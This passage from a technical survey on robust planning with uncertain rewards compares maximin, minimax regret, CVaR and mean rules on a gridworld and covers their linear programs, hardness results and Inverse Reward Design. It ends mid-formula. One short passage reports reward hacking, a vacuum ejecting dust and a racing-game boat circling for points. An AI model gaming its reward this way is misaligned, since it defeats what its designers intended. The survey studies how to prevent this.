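On the two-route grid, the threshold is 2 extra steps under the mean rule and 20 under maximin, and the detour of 4 lies between them. The thresholds differ by a factor of 1/p, so the rules give different answers for a wider range of detours when the harm is less probable. At p = 0.001, not even one extra step to avoid the strip is worth taking under the mean rule, while up to 20 still are under maximin. With more than two candidates, the mean extra penalty per cell replaces pc, and the largest replaces c.

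A minimax-regret planner compares D, the regret of an unnecessary detour, with cn − D, the regret of crossing when the detour would have been better. If it can't randomize, it crosses when D > cn/2. If it can, it crosses with probability D/(cn), as long as D < cn.

Since the cells share a weight, each rule's threshold is proportional to n, so a rule can be summarized by the number of extra steps it allows to avoid one unknown cell. The detour on the two-route grid adds 2 steps per cell avoided, so the planner crosses if the rule's number is below 2.

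| Rule (c = 10, p = 0.1) | Extra steps accepted per unknown cell | Takes the short route |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 90% or lower | 0 | Yes |
| Mean rule | 1 | Yes |
| Mean minus k standard deviations | 1 + 3k | If k < 1/3 |
| CVaR, worst share q (at least 0.1) | 1/q | If q > 0.5 |
| Soft-robust, worst 10% | 10 − 9λ | If λ > 8/9 |
| Hurwicz | 10(1 − a) | If a > 0.8 |
| Minimax regret without a coin | 5 | No |
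| Value at risk, above 90% | 10 | No |
| Maximin | 10 | No |

Dividing a number in the middle column by 10 gives the probability of "costly" at which the mean rule would behave the same way. This probability is 0.5 for minimax regret and 0.4 for CVaR over the worst 25%. Settings for k, q and λ can therefore be converted into each other on this grid, so a designer can choose whichever is easiest to explain to the owner.

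The proportionality to n depends on the shared weight. If σ is the standard deviation of the penalty for one cell, crossing n cells that share it multiplies the uncertain amount by n, and the standard deviation of the return is nσ. If each cell has its own independent penalty, the variances add up to nσ² and the standard deviation is only √n × σ. Here σ is 10 × 0.3 = 3:

| Unknown cells crossed | Standard deviation, shared weight | Standard deviation, independent weights |
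|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 25 | 75 | 15 |
| 100 | 300 | 30 |

A planner that wrongly assumes cells' penalties are independent will underestimate the risk of long crossings. With k = 1, it would accept up to 130 extra steps to avoid 100 unknown cells, but up to 400 if it modeled them all as the same terrain. This mistake is easy to make if the planner stores a separate uncertain reward for each cell instead of a weight for each feature. Even a weak correlation between cells matters over a long crossing. If the penalties of any two cells have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total penalty over 100 cells is 99, more than three times the figure for independent cells.

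### One worst case for the path or one for each step

With several unknown features, there are two ways to calculate a worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define both. The planner can look for the single candidate that is worst for the path as a whole:

minᵢ [wᵢ · φ(s₀) + … + wᵢ · φ(s_T)]

Or it can look for the worst candidate again at every step and add up the results:

minᵢ wᵢ · φ(s₀) + … + minᵢ wᵢ · φ(s_T)

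The per-step total is never higher than the per-path one. On the two-route grid they agree, because the costly candidate is the worst one for both cells of the strip. They can differ when the worst candidate varies from cell to cell. Suppose that exactly one of terrains A and B carries an extra penalty of 10 per cell, and that a route crosses one cell of each. The route loses 10 whichever candidate is true, and the per-path calculation gives this figure. The per-step calculation applies the penalty on both cells, for a loss of 20, which is impossible under either candidate. If a known route were 15 steps longer, a per-step planner would take it and always end up 5 worse off than if it had crossed.

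The per-step method amounts to maximin over a larger set of candidates, called a rectangular set, in which each cell can take its worst value regardless of the others. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026), which deals with sequences of treatment decisions with uncertain effects, uses rectangularity to compute the worst case over a whole trajectory by working backward one step at a time. For uncertain rewards, Regan and Boutilier reject the step-by-step approach to minimax regret. They describe the choice of reward function as a game against an adversary, and letting the adversary choose new rewards at each stage would give it too much power.

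When maximin uses one candidate for the whole path, its choice at a junction can also depend on where the trip began. Suppose again that exactly one of A and B carries a penalty of 10 per cell, and that a robot at a junction can either cross one cell of B or take 5 extra steps. If the trip begins there, the crossing could lose 10, so maximin selects the extra steps. If the trip began with a cell of A, crossing B brings the total loss to 10 under both candidates, while the extra steps bring it to 15 if A is the penalized terrain, so maximin selects the crossing. Grand-Clément gives a two-state example of the same effect, in which no single policy is best for every starting point. If the robot that began with A recalculated at the junction and counted only what lay ahead, it would abandon its original plan and take the extra steps. A per-step planner has neither problem, since it assigns B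 a penalty of 10 wherever the trip began.

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) proposes a middle course for uncertain MDPs in general. Each state has a nominal reward and a range around it, but only a limited number of states may depart from their nominal values. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) describes this limit as a budget that prevents every state from taking its worst value at once, which is rare in practice. With a budget of one state, the route over A and B loses 10, as it should. But the same budget gives the short route on the two-route grid a worst return of −16 instead of −26, because only one of the two cells may depart from its nominal reward. A budget therefore suits errors that arise separately in each state better than it suits an unknown weight that many cells share.

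The per-step method has a practical advantage when the candidates are samples from a posterior. Suppose A and B are each costly with probability 0.1, this time independently, so that both are costly with probability 0.01. Fifty samples have a 99% chance of including at least one in which A is costly and at least one in which B is, but only about a 39% chance of including a single sample in which both are. So the per-path calculation usually misses the true worst case, while the per-step calculation constructs it by combining different samples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this made the per-step method more robust in their trials.

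### What the returns are measured from

Cautious rules compare returns under different candidates, so they depend on where each candidate's zero lies. For example, an agent might have to go left or right. Going left returns 5 under the first candidate and 1 under the second, written (5, 1), and going right returns (0, 2). Maximin compares the lowest return for each action, 1 and 0, and selects left. If we instead measure returns relative to going right, by subtracting 0 under the first candidate and 2 under the second, left becomes (5, −1), right becomes (0, 0), and maximin selects right. The choice changes even though left is still better by 5 under the first candidate and worse by 1 under the second.

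Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the problem in terms of features. Shifting all feature values by a constant vector φ₀ adds wᵢ · φ₀ to every option's return under candidate i. The mean rule's choice stays the same, but the added amount differs between candidates, so it can change which candidate is worst. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. If one option's feature values all happen to be zero, maximin selects that option unless another is better under every candidate.

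On the two-route grid, maximin can be made to give any answer:

| Returns measured from | Short route (harmless, costly) | Long route (harmless, costly) | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero under both candidates | (−6, −26) | (−10, −10) | Long |
| The long route | (4, −16) | (0, 0) | Long |
| The short route | (0, 0) | (−4, 16) | Short |
| The better route under each candidate | (0, −16) | (−4, 0) | Long |
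| The worse route under each candidate | (4, 0) | (0, 16) | Tie |

The usual result for the grid therefore depends on the convention in the top row, which an inferred candidate may not follow. If the costly candidate also gave a bonus of 100 for reaching the goal, which both routes do, the returns would be (−6, 74) and (−10, 90). Maximin would then select the short route, because the costly candidate would never be the worst case and so would not affect the choice. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) examines this situation with the example of a firm that always earns more in a boom than in a recession, so maximin depends only on the recession. The paper shows that the standard axioms for maximin no longer single it out in such cases, since a rule based only on the boom also satisfies them.

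A planner needs a reference point that means something, and each choice makes some behavior the default. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider three. They can set the value of the initial state to zero, in which case a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. They can subtract the value of the average feature counts from the designer's training environment, so that an uncertain robot tries to reproduce what it would have encountered there. Or they can subtract, for each candidate, a quantity that reflects how much reward is available overall:

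cᵢ = log Σ exp(wᵢ · f), summed over all paths

With continuous paths, the sum becomes an integral. The largest return dominates the sum when returns are far apart. If we count only the two routes on the grid, c is −5.98 for the harmless candidate and −10.00 for the costly one. The short route then scores (−0.02, −16) and the long one (−4.02, 0), which are almost exactly the negatives of their regrets.

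When demonstrations are available, Brown and colleagues' method can subtract the demonstrator's return from the agent's under each candidate. CVaR then measures how far the agent might fall short of the demonstrator, so terrain the demonstrator never visited counts as risky, while risk that the two share cancels out.

This cancellation can prevent some of maximin's worst mistakes, such as crossing the strip because of a one-in-a-billion candidate that subtracts 30 from every known cell. If the reference point is a 10-step trip over known ground, every candidate, including this one, gives the long route a score of 0. The short route's worst score is still −16, so the robot takes the long route.

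### Rescaling, added routes and split candidates

Minimax regret doesn't need an outside reference point, because it measures every plan from the best one under the same candidate. If a constant b is added to all returns under candidate i, the regret becomes

[max_g (wᵢ · g) + b] − [wᵢ · f + b]

and b cancels. In the example of left and right, the regrets are (0, 1) for left and (5, 0) for right, both before and after the shift, so the rule selects left each time.

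Rescaling the returns under one candidate changes the regrets and can change the rule's choice. Multiplying all returns under the second candidate by 10 makes left's regrets (0, 10), while right's stay at (5, 0), so the rule now selects right. On the two-route grid, multiplying the harmless candidate's weights by 5 raises the long route's largest regret to 20, above the short route's 16, so the agent crosses. Puppe and Schlag stress that the rule requires comparisons between states, such as whether a loss of 4 under one candidate is smaller than a loss of 16 under another, even though it is based on differences within each state.

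*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) began the practice of comparing decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) present two axioms that distinguish the main rules. Bonus invariance requires that adding a constant to every return under one candidate should not change the choice, and maximin and the Hurwicz rule violate it. Minimax regret satisfies bonus invariance but violates row adjunction, which requires that adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is itself selected.

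For example, suppose the known route has 18 steps and so returns −18 under both candidates. Its largest regret is 12 and the short route's is 8, so minimax regret selects the short route. Now add a 12-step route that crosses one cell of gravel. The harmless candidate's weights subtract 10 for the gravel, while the costly candidate's weights subtract nothing.

| Route | Return (harmless, costly) | Largest regret without gravel route | Largest regret with gravel route |
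|---|---|---|---|
| Short | (−6, −26) | 8 | 14 |
| Known, 18 steps | (−18, −18) | 12 | 12 |
| Gravel | (−22, −12) | – | 16 |

The agent switches from the short route to the known one because of a gravel route that it doesn't take. One possible defense of the rule is that the gravel route is relevant because it shows how much better an owner who minds the tracks could have done. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses switches of this kind as a behavioral sign that a chooser perceives ambiguity. Under this rule, a planner that shortens its list of routes to save computing time may change its choice among those that remain.

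Gustafsson (2022) notes in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that maximin and minimax regret can also fail to prefer a clearly better plan. If the known route had 26 steps, maximin would rate it equal to the short route because both have a worst return of −26, although the short route is never worse and has a 90% chance of being 20 better. Minimax regret would rate a plan with returns of (−10, −12) equal to the original long route because both have a largest regret of 4. The practical remedy is to break ties with the mean.

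Gustafsson's main subject is what happens when someone divides a candidate into several. The Laplace rule gives every candidate the same probability and averages over them. With two candidates on the two-route grid, "costly" gets a probability of 0.5 and the agent takes the detour. But if the designer lists nine reasons why an owner might not mind the tracks and makes each a separate candidate, the probability of "costly" falls to 0.1 and the agent takes the short path. Duplicates don't change the choice under maximin or minimax regret, which seems to be an advantage of those rules.

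Gustafsson argues that every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities is sensitive to such splits. Options with returns of (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good by symmetry. If splitting the second candidate makes no difference, then (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) are equally good too. By symmetry again, (1, 2, 2) is as good as (2, 2, 1). If equal ranking is transitive and doesn't depend on which other options are available, (2, 1, 1) must be as good as (2, 2, 1), even though (2, 2, 1) is never worse and is better under one candidate. A rule must therefore give up at least one of these conditions. A planner with a posterior can avoid the problem by dividing a candidate's probability when it splits that candidate, which leaves the mean, standard deviation, value at risk and CVaR unchanged.

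## Computing robust plans: algorithms and hardness results

A planner on the two-route grid can score both routes and pick one. But a board of 16,384 cells with four actions in each has 4^16,384 policies that fix one action per cell, too many to list. A planner can instead search over occupancy frequencies, which turns most of the decision rules into linear programs. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Known algorithms solve any linear program in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

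A set of numbers x(s, a) gives the occupancy frequencies of some policy exactly when none is negative and every state s satisfies

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′), summed over all s′ and a′

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left side is the discounted number of visits to s, and the right side adds up the starts in s and the arrivals from other states. Maximizing the sum of r(s, a) · x(s, a) under these equations solves the ordinary planning problem with one known reward function. To read off the policy, the planner divides each x(s, a) by the total for its state, which gives the probability of choosing a in s. Abbeel and Ng's gridworld needs 65,536 unknowns and 16,384 equations.

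### Adding the candidate rewards

The return under candidate i is rᵢ · x, which is linear in x. For maximin, the planner adds one unknown, t, and one constraint per candidate, t ≤ rᵢ · x. Maximizing t raises it to the lowest return among the candidates. Minimax regret over a finite list also needs each candidate's best possible return, Vᵢ, as an input. The planner first computes each Vᵢ by solving one ordinary planning problem per candidate, then minimizes δ subject to Vᵢ − rᵢ · x ≤ δ for every candidate i. With a thousand candidates, the planner solves 1,001 linear programs.

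CVaR contains the expression max(0, σ − return), which isn't linear. Brown and colleagues replace it with an auxiliary unknown zᵢ for each candidate and require zᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢ · x. The program for the worst share q is then

maximize σ − (1/q) · Σ pᵢzᵢ

Increasing any zᵢ lowers the objective, so the solver sets each zᵢ to the smallest value the constraints allow, max(0, σ − rᵢ · x). The soft-robust objective is 1 − λ times this objective plus λ times the mean return, so it is also linear.

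On the two-route grid, all the occupancy frequencies depend on the probability x of taking the short route, and the returns are −10 + 4x and −10 − 16x, as before.

| Rule | Objective | Constraints from the candidates | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rule | maximize −10 + 2x | none | x = 1 |
| Maximin | maximize t | t ≤ −10 + 4x, t ≤ −10 − 16x | x = 0 |
| Minimax regret | minimize δ | δ ≥ 4 − 4x, δ ≥ 16x | x = 0.2 |
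| CVaR, worst 25% | maximize σ − 4(0.9z₁ + 0.1z₂) | z₁ ≥ σ + 10 − 4x, z₂ ≥ σ + 10 + 16x, both z ≥ 0 | x = 0 |

Solvers also return a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how much the optimum would change if the constraint were slightly looser. In the regret program, the multipliers are 0.8 for the harmless candidate and 0.2 for the costly one. These are the probabilities at which the mean rule would rank the routes equally. Grand-Clément proves a general version of this link for maximin. If the set of reward functions is closed, bounded and convex, the best guaranteed return equals the best return under the least favorable reward function in the set. A designer can therefore use the multipliers to see which prior a cautious plan implicitly relies on and judge whether that prior is plausible.

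These programs are practical at moderate sizes. Brown and colleagues solved the soft-robust program for a 60-by-60 gridworld in an average of 119 seconds, using a standard solver on a laptop. They compare this with an earlier method that applied CVaR to chance events under a known reward function and took two hours on a grid of similar size. Linear rewards allow a smaller formulation. With a thousand candidates on Abbeel and Ng's board, the candidate constraints would contain about 65 million coefficients, one for each combination of candidate, state and action. Adding the 64 feature counts as unknowns, each tied to x by one equation, reduces the total to about 130,000.

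The percentile rule has no such program. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest return guaranteed under at least 90 of them. If the ten to ignore were known, maximin on the rest would solve the problem, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten. Brown and colleagues, citing Delage and Mannor, report that optimizing value at risk in an MDP with uncertain rewards is NP-hard. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would also yield efficient methods for many other problems that have no known ones, and most computer scientists think that no such method exists.

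The result covers arbitrary distributions over rewards, and some special cases are easier. If the weights have a joint normal distribution, the return of any plan is also normally distributed, and each percentile below the median equals the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations. This is concave in x, so standard convex optimization can maximize it.

### The worst case at each step and over the whole path

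A planner that assumes the worst separately at each step can use a standard algorithm. For every state and action, it takes the lowest reward that any candidate reward function assigns, then solves an ordinary MDP with these rewards by working backward from the goal.

When a path is evaluated under the one candidate set of weights that is worst for the whole path, working backward fails because the best way to continue from a cell depends on what the agent has already crossed. Maximin is still a linear program, but it has to be solved for the whole path at once.

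A robot that replans halfway can therefore undo its own precautions. Take terrains A and B again, exactly one of which carries an extra penalty of 10 per cell. The robot has crossed one cell of A and can finish through a second one, or through a cell of B with one extra step. Leaving out the steps that both options share, the returns are:

| Measured from | Finish through | If A is costly | If B is costly | Worst case |
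|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start | A | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| The start | B | −11 | −11 | −11 |
| The midpoint | A | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| The midpoint | B | −1 | −11 | −11 |

Over the whole trip, maximin selects B, whose worst-case total is −11, over A, whose worst-case total is −20. A robot that recalculates at the midpoint and counts only the reward still ahead selects A, with a worst case of −10 against −11 for B, even though it has learned nothing new. If A turns out to be the high-penalty terrain, the robot's total is −20, which its original plan had ruled out.

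The mean rule doesn't reverse itself in this way. At equal odds, it selects A from both points, since the loss on the first cell lowers both options' averages equally. Minimax regret also selects A both times, because the earlier loss cancels when the planner compares only the two ways to finish. A's largest regret is 9, against 11 for the other option. The loss doesn't cancel if the planner still measures regret against plans it could have chosen at the start but can no longer carry out.

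One remedy is to keep the original plan. Another is to record the return Lᵢ already collected under each candidate and replan with the maximin constraints t ≤ Lᵢ + rᵢ · x. In the example, the recorded return is −10 if A is costly and 0 if B is, which restores the choice of B. When moves have random results, this solves only part of the problem, because the original plan balanced losses across all the places the agent might have reached, and the record covers only the place it did reach.

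### When a simple policy is enough

The robot needs a record of its history to recompute its plan but not to carry it out. Grand-Clément proves that if the set of reward functions is closed and bounded, some stationary policy is optimal under maximin, even among policies that use the whole history. The proof relies on every history-dependent policy having the same occupancy frequencies as some stationary policy. When transitions are known and rewards are unobserved, the two policies therefore have the same return under every candidate reward function.

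The proof fails if the candidates disagree about transitions. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions and a discount factor of ½. In the first model, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while the other leaves the agent where it is. In the second model, the roles are reversed and the reward is 4. An agent that tries the first action and then the second gets 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. A stationary policy can't alternate, and the best it can guarantee is about 0.93. Memory helps because an agent still in place after its first move has learned which model it is in.

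The optimal stationary policy may have to randomize, as in the example in which only one of two actions gives a reward. Forbidding randomization makes the computation much harder. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor and, at each of several junctions, must choose between equally long stretches of terrain A and terrain B. Exactly one terrain carries a penalty of 1 per unit of length, but the agent does not know which. With lengths of 3, 5 and 7, the best fixed plan crosses 8 units of one terrain and 7 of the other, so its worst-case loss is 8. An agent that tosses a coin at each junction has an expected loss of 7.5, whichever terrain is penalized.

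Finding the best fixed plan for a longer corridor means splitting a list of numbers into two groups whose sums are as equal as possible. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. Maximin without randomization is therefore NP-hard even with two candidate rewards and deterministic moves, although with only two candidates it is hard only when the lengths are very large numbers. Minimax regret is NP-hard in the same way, because the best plan under either candidate avoids the penalized terrain and has zero loss, so every plan's regret equals its loss.

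Owners and regulators may still prefer deterministic plans. Grand-Clément points out that randomized policies can be hard to explain, for instance in medicine, where they would mean choosing a patient's treatment at random.

### Minimax regret when the rewards have only bounds

Often only limits on the rewards are known, such as a penalty for the strip somewhere between 0 and 10, rather than a list of candidate reward functions. Such limits define a polytope, a flat-sided region containing infinitely many reward functions. A maximin plan remains easy to compute. If each reward has its own lower and upper bound, the worst case for every plan puts all rewards at their lower bounds, because occupancy frequencies are never negative, so it is enough to solve an ordinary MDP with those rewards. For polytopes with constraints that link several rewards, Grand-Clément uses linear programming duality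 to reduce the problem to a single linear program.

Minimax regret is harder because each reward function comes with its own best policy. In Regan and Boutilier's game against an adversary, the planner picks occupancy frequencies f, and the adversary replies with a reward function r and a rival policy g that make r · g − r · f as large as possible. The planner would need one constraint for every reply. Regan and Boutilier's method, constraint generation, adds only the replies that turn out to matter, by alternating between two problems:

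1. The master problem is a linear program that finds the plan with the smallest largest regret against the replies collected so far.
2. The subproblem finds the adversary's best reply to that plan. If the resulting regret is higher than the master problem's value, the reply joins the collection and the master problem runs again. If the two values agree, the plan is optimal.

On the two-route grid with a penalty between 0 and 10 per cell, the method needs three rounds if it starts from the short route:

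| Round | Probability of the short route | Regret according to the master problem | Adversary's best reply | Actual largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Penalty 10, long route | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Penalty 0, short route | 4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 | Either of the above | 3.2 |

The subproblem takes the most computation. The adversary chooses both r and g, and the objective multiplies them, so it isn't linear. Regan and Boutilier rewrite it as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each state-action pair has an unknown that equals 1 if the rival policy takes that action in that state and 0 if not. A large constant relaxes the value equation for every action the rival policy does not take. An MDP with 90 states and 10 actions needs 900 of these 0-1 unknowns.

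In tests on randomly generated MDPs, few constraints were enough, and the gap between the two regret figures shrank quickly in the early rounds. A planner can therefore stop early and still have a valid bound on its plan's regret. But the exact method's running time grew faster than the number of states, and Regan and Boutilier consider it feasible only for small MDPs. Their approximation lets the 0-or-1 unknowns take fractional values, then computes the true regret for the resulting reward function. With this approximation, each minimax regret computation took less than 3 seconds on a server-allocation problem with 90 states and 10 actions. On random MDPs, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. But the approximation can miss the adversary's best reply, so it may underestimate regret. To get a guarantee, a user would have to solve the exact subproblem at least once, on the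 final plan.

Regret is a convex function of the reward, so the adversary can always maximize it at a corner of the polytope. With separate bounds on k weights, there are 2ᵏ corners. For ten weights, a planner can list all 1,024 corners and solve 1,025 linear programs. For 64 weights, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ corners. The feasibility of computing exact minimax regret therefore depends more on the number of features than on the size of the board.

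The algorithm in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) first lists the rival policies worth considering, which are those optimal for some reward function within the bounds. These policies are called nondominated, and each is optimal in its own region of the polytope. The algorithm computes the boundaries of one region, crosses each boundary, solves the MDP on the other side and continues until it finds no new policies. On the two-route grid, the short route is optimal for penalties from 0 to 2 per cell and the long route from 2 to 10, so the algorithm finds both by crossing one boundary. Once the list is complete, a linear program finds the minimax-regret policy.

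There can be as many nondominated policies as there are ways to assign an action to every state, which for 64 states and 5 actions is more than 10⁴⁴. In random problems of that size, Oh and Kim found far fewer, on average about 1,250 when the reward had three free dimensions and about 10,700 when it had four. An approximate version of the algorithm, which collects only some of the policies, came within 1% of the minimax regret in 32.5 seconds on the four-dimensional problems. The earlier algorithm by Regan and Boutilier that Oh and Kim set out to improve needed 243 seconds to come within 5%. Still, computing minimax regret over a polytope of rewards is NP-hard in general, even when the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain, a result that Oh and Kim attribute to Xu and Mannor.

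Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the whole-path problem by splitting regret into steps. Under a fixed candidate, a policy's regret is the sum of the gaps in value between each action it takes and the best action available at that point. The planner can then work backward as usual while an adversary picks a new candidate at every step. Rigter and colleagues state that this method computes regret exactly when the unknown quantities for different states and actions vary independently, and overestimates it otherwise.

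The claim of exactness appears too strong. Suppose a robot can finish at once at a cost of 2, or go to a junction. From the junction, it can cross a strip that costs either 0 or 10, or take a known path that costs 4. Only the strip's cost is unknown, so no costs are correlated. A robot that goes to the junction and takes the known path has a regret of 4 if the strip is free and 2 if it is costly, so its maximum regret is 4. The step-by-step method gives 6, because it adds a gap of 2 for the first move, assuming a costly strip, and a gap of 4 for the second, assuming a free one. The best alternative at each step depends on rewards elsewhere, so letting the adversary switch candidate reward functions between steps distorts the comparison even when rewards are independent. This supports Regan and Boutilier's decision not to split regret by steps.

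As a compromise for correlated uncertainty, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary switch candidates only every n steps. A larger n brings the estimate closer to the true regret but takes longer to compute. The result is still useful as a cautious estimate. An adversary that can switch at every step can also stay with one candidate, so the resulting estimate never understates a policy's largest regret.

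### Why uncertain transitions are harder

The return is linear in the rewards, so the difference between the returns of two policies is always largest at an extreme value of an unknown reward. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) shows that this need not hold for unknown transition probabilities. In its example, two policies differ in return by x(1 − x)/(4 − x), where x is an unknown probability. The difference is zero at both extremes and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54. It is nonlinear because one policy repeats the same uncertain move, so x affects its return more than once. A planner that checked only the extremes would conclude that the policies are equally good.

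Engelen and colleagues prove that finding a single policy with minimal regret is NP-hard when transition probabilities are uncertain, even if those probabilities vary independently for each state and action and the policy may randomize. They assume fixed, known rewards, so the result doesn't carry over to uncertainty about reward weights.

Grand-Clément proves that when rewards and transitions are both uncertain, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard if the reward depends on the next state and the uncertainty set links rewards to transition probabilities, and credits ChatGPT with finding the proof. The construction needs only one uncertain state, from which the agent jumps to a random node of a network. The reward for landing on a node depends on the probabilities of its neighbors, so the expected reward contains products of unknown probabilities, which make the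 problem hard. The minimum expected reward gives the size of the largest group of nodes that are all connected to each other, and finding that size is a standard NP-hard problem. Finding the worst-case return is tractable if the reward doesn't depend on the next state and the set of possible rewards and transitions is convex and treats each state separately.

### Preparing a few policies in advance

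Lutz and colleagues consider a planner that prepares k policies and learns which candidate model is true just before acting. They prove that finding the best k policies is NP-hard, even for k = 1. To prove this, they translate the Boolean satisfiability problem into an MDP. Each variable is a state, where the agent's action sets the variable to true or false. Each clause is a candidate model, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 if its choices satisfy the clause. A policy with zero regret exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. In this proof, the candidate models differ in where actions lead, and policies must be deterministic and memoryless.

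Machine maintenance is the only one of the six types of benchmark problem in Lutz and colleagues' paper whose candidates differ in rewards alone. The agent can wait, or it can service, repair or replace the machine. Three possible repair costs and six replacement costs make 18 candidates. For one policy and 501 states, their search method proved its answer optimal in 9 seconds. An earlier mixed-integer method found an equally good policy but reached the five-minute limit without proving that the policy was nearly optimal. For two policies, the search method handled up to 501 states or 100 candidates within about 100 seconds.

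The maintenance problem needs the search only because the policies can't randomize. If they could, the one-policy version would require solving only 18 ordinary planning problems and one linear program. With two policies, the planner would also have to decide which candidates share a policy. There are 131,071 ways to divide 18 candidates into two groups, and each extra candidate roughly doubles that number.

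Engelen and colleagues prepare sets of policies for uncertain transitions. In a model of climate control for a data center, going from one policy to two reduced the largest regret they observed from 14.28 to 3.86, and ten policies reduced it to 0.80. Their agent isn't told which model is true, so it tries out the policies and compares the returns. An agent that can't observe its rewards has no returns to compare, so a prepared set is useful for uncertain weights only if a person reveals which candidate is right.

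### Errors from sampling the candidates

A linear program can be solved exactly and still give a poor plan if its list of candidates is a bad sample. The probability that N independent samples all miss a candidate of probability p is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 37% for p = 0.01 and N = 100.

Rules that depend most on the tail need the most samples. Suppose that "costly" has a probability of 0.01 on the two-route grid and that the planner draws 100 samples. Maximin takes the detour if at least one sample is costly and the short route otherwise. Two robots using maximin with the same posterior would therefore choose different routes 46% of the time, purely because their random draws differ. CVaR over the worst 10% is steadier. Its true score for the short route is −8, so it should select that route, and it selects the detour only if three or more samples are costly, which has a probability of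 about 8%. The mean rule would need more than 20 costly samples to make the same mistake, which practically never happens.

The samples are rarely independent in practice. Successive samples from Markov chain Monte Carlo resemble each other, so 2,000 of them contain less information than 2,000 independent samples would. Brown and colleagues discard the first 500 samples and then keep every fifth one to reduce this effect.

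The solver selects the plan that does best on the sampled candidates, and part of that plan's advantage is luck. Optimization therefore also biases the reported score upward, whether the objective is the mean, CVaR or maximin. A planner can check for this with little computation by scoring the finished plan on fresh samples. The check needs 299 independent samples for a 95% chance of including a candidate of probability 0.01, and 2,995 for a candidate of probability 0.001.

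## Gridworld experiments with a designer's incomplete reward

A planner needs evidence about what people want to form its list of candidate rewards, and often the main evidence is a reward function that a designer has already written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began the work of treating such a reward function as evidence and planning cautiously where it leaves the designer's intent uncertain. In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She expects it to encounter lawns and dirt paths. If it encounters lava, her reward function assigns the lava a value she never considered, and the robot may drive straight in.

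This is a negative side effect, a harm that follows from something the designer left out. The method is also meant to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way the designer didn't intend. For example, a vacuum cleaner might eject dust to collect it again, and a boat in a racing game went in circles to gather points instead of finishing the race.

### The designer's reward as evidence

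Inverse Reward Design (IRD) is the problem of inferring a designer's true reward function from the proxy reward she wrote. The robot knows the training environment, the proxies Alice could have written and how an agent would behave under each of them. The key assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a proxy the higher the true reward of the behavior it produces in the training environment. This only requires her to have adjusted the numbers until the robot behaved well on the maps she tried, even if the proxy doesn't describe what she wants.

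Let w̃ be the weights of the proxy, w a candidate for the true weights, and φ̃ the expected feature counts of a robot that plans with w̃ on the training map. The probability that Alice writes w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

The number β measures her competence. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows she almost always picks one of the best. Z(w) is a normalizing constant, the total of the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

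P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Suppose the training map is the two-route grid with grass in place of the unknown terrain. Alice's proxy subtracts 1 per step and 10 per grass cell, so the robot takes the long route, which returns −10 whether or not she really minds grass. Let half of the available proxies lead to each route, and let β be 0.5. If she does mind, the short route returns −26 under her true reward, and the probability that she writes a proxy leading to the long route is

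e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻¹³) = 0.9997

If she doesn't mind, the short route returns −6 and the probability is

e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻³) = 0.12

A robot that started with even odds now has a posterior probability of 0.89 that grass is costly.

### Two approximations to the normalizing constant

The numerator is e⁻⁵ in both calculations, so the entire update comes from Z(w), which measures how good the alternatives would have been. Without Z(w), the posterior would also be higher for any candidate that gave high rewards to every path.

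Z(w) is hard to compute because each of its terms requires solving a planning problem. If each of four weights can take 19 values, the robot must solve 130,321 of these problems, and with continuous weights the sum becomes an integral. Z(w) sums over proxies, whereas the denominator of Bayes' rule sums over true rewards. The two are easy to confuse, and a conference reviewer of the draft by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked why the integral was over proxies.

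One approximation samples a limited number of proxies, plans once for each and adds up the results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add a term for the candidate itself:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w · φᵢ)

Here φᵢ holds the feature counts of the plan for the i-th sampled proxy, and φ_w those of the best plan for w. The grass example suggests why the extra term is useful. If the robot samples only one proxy, and it leads to the long route, then without the extra term Z equals the numerator under both candidates and the posterior stays at 0.5. With the extra term, Z for the "harmless" candidate also includes the short route, which is the best plan under that candidate, and the posterior for "costly" rises to 0.81.

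The other approximation sums over paths instead of proxies:

Z(w) = (Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)), summed over all paths ξ)^β

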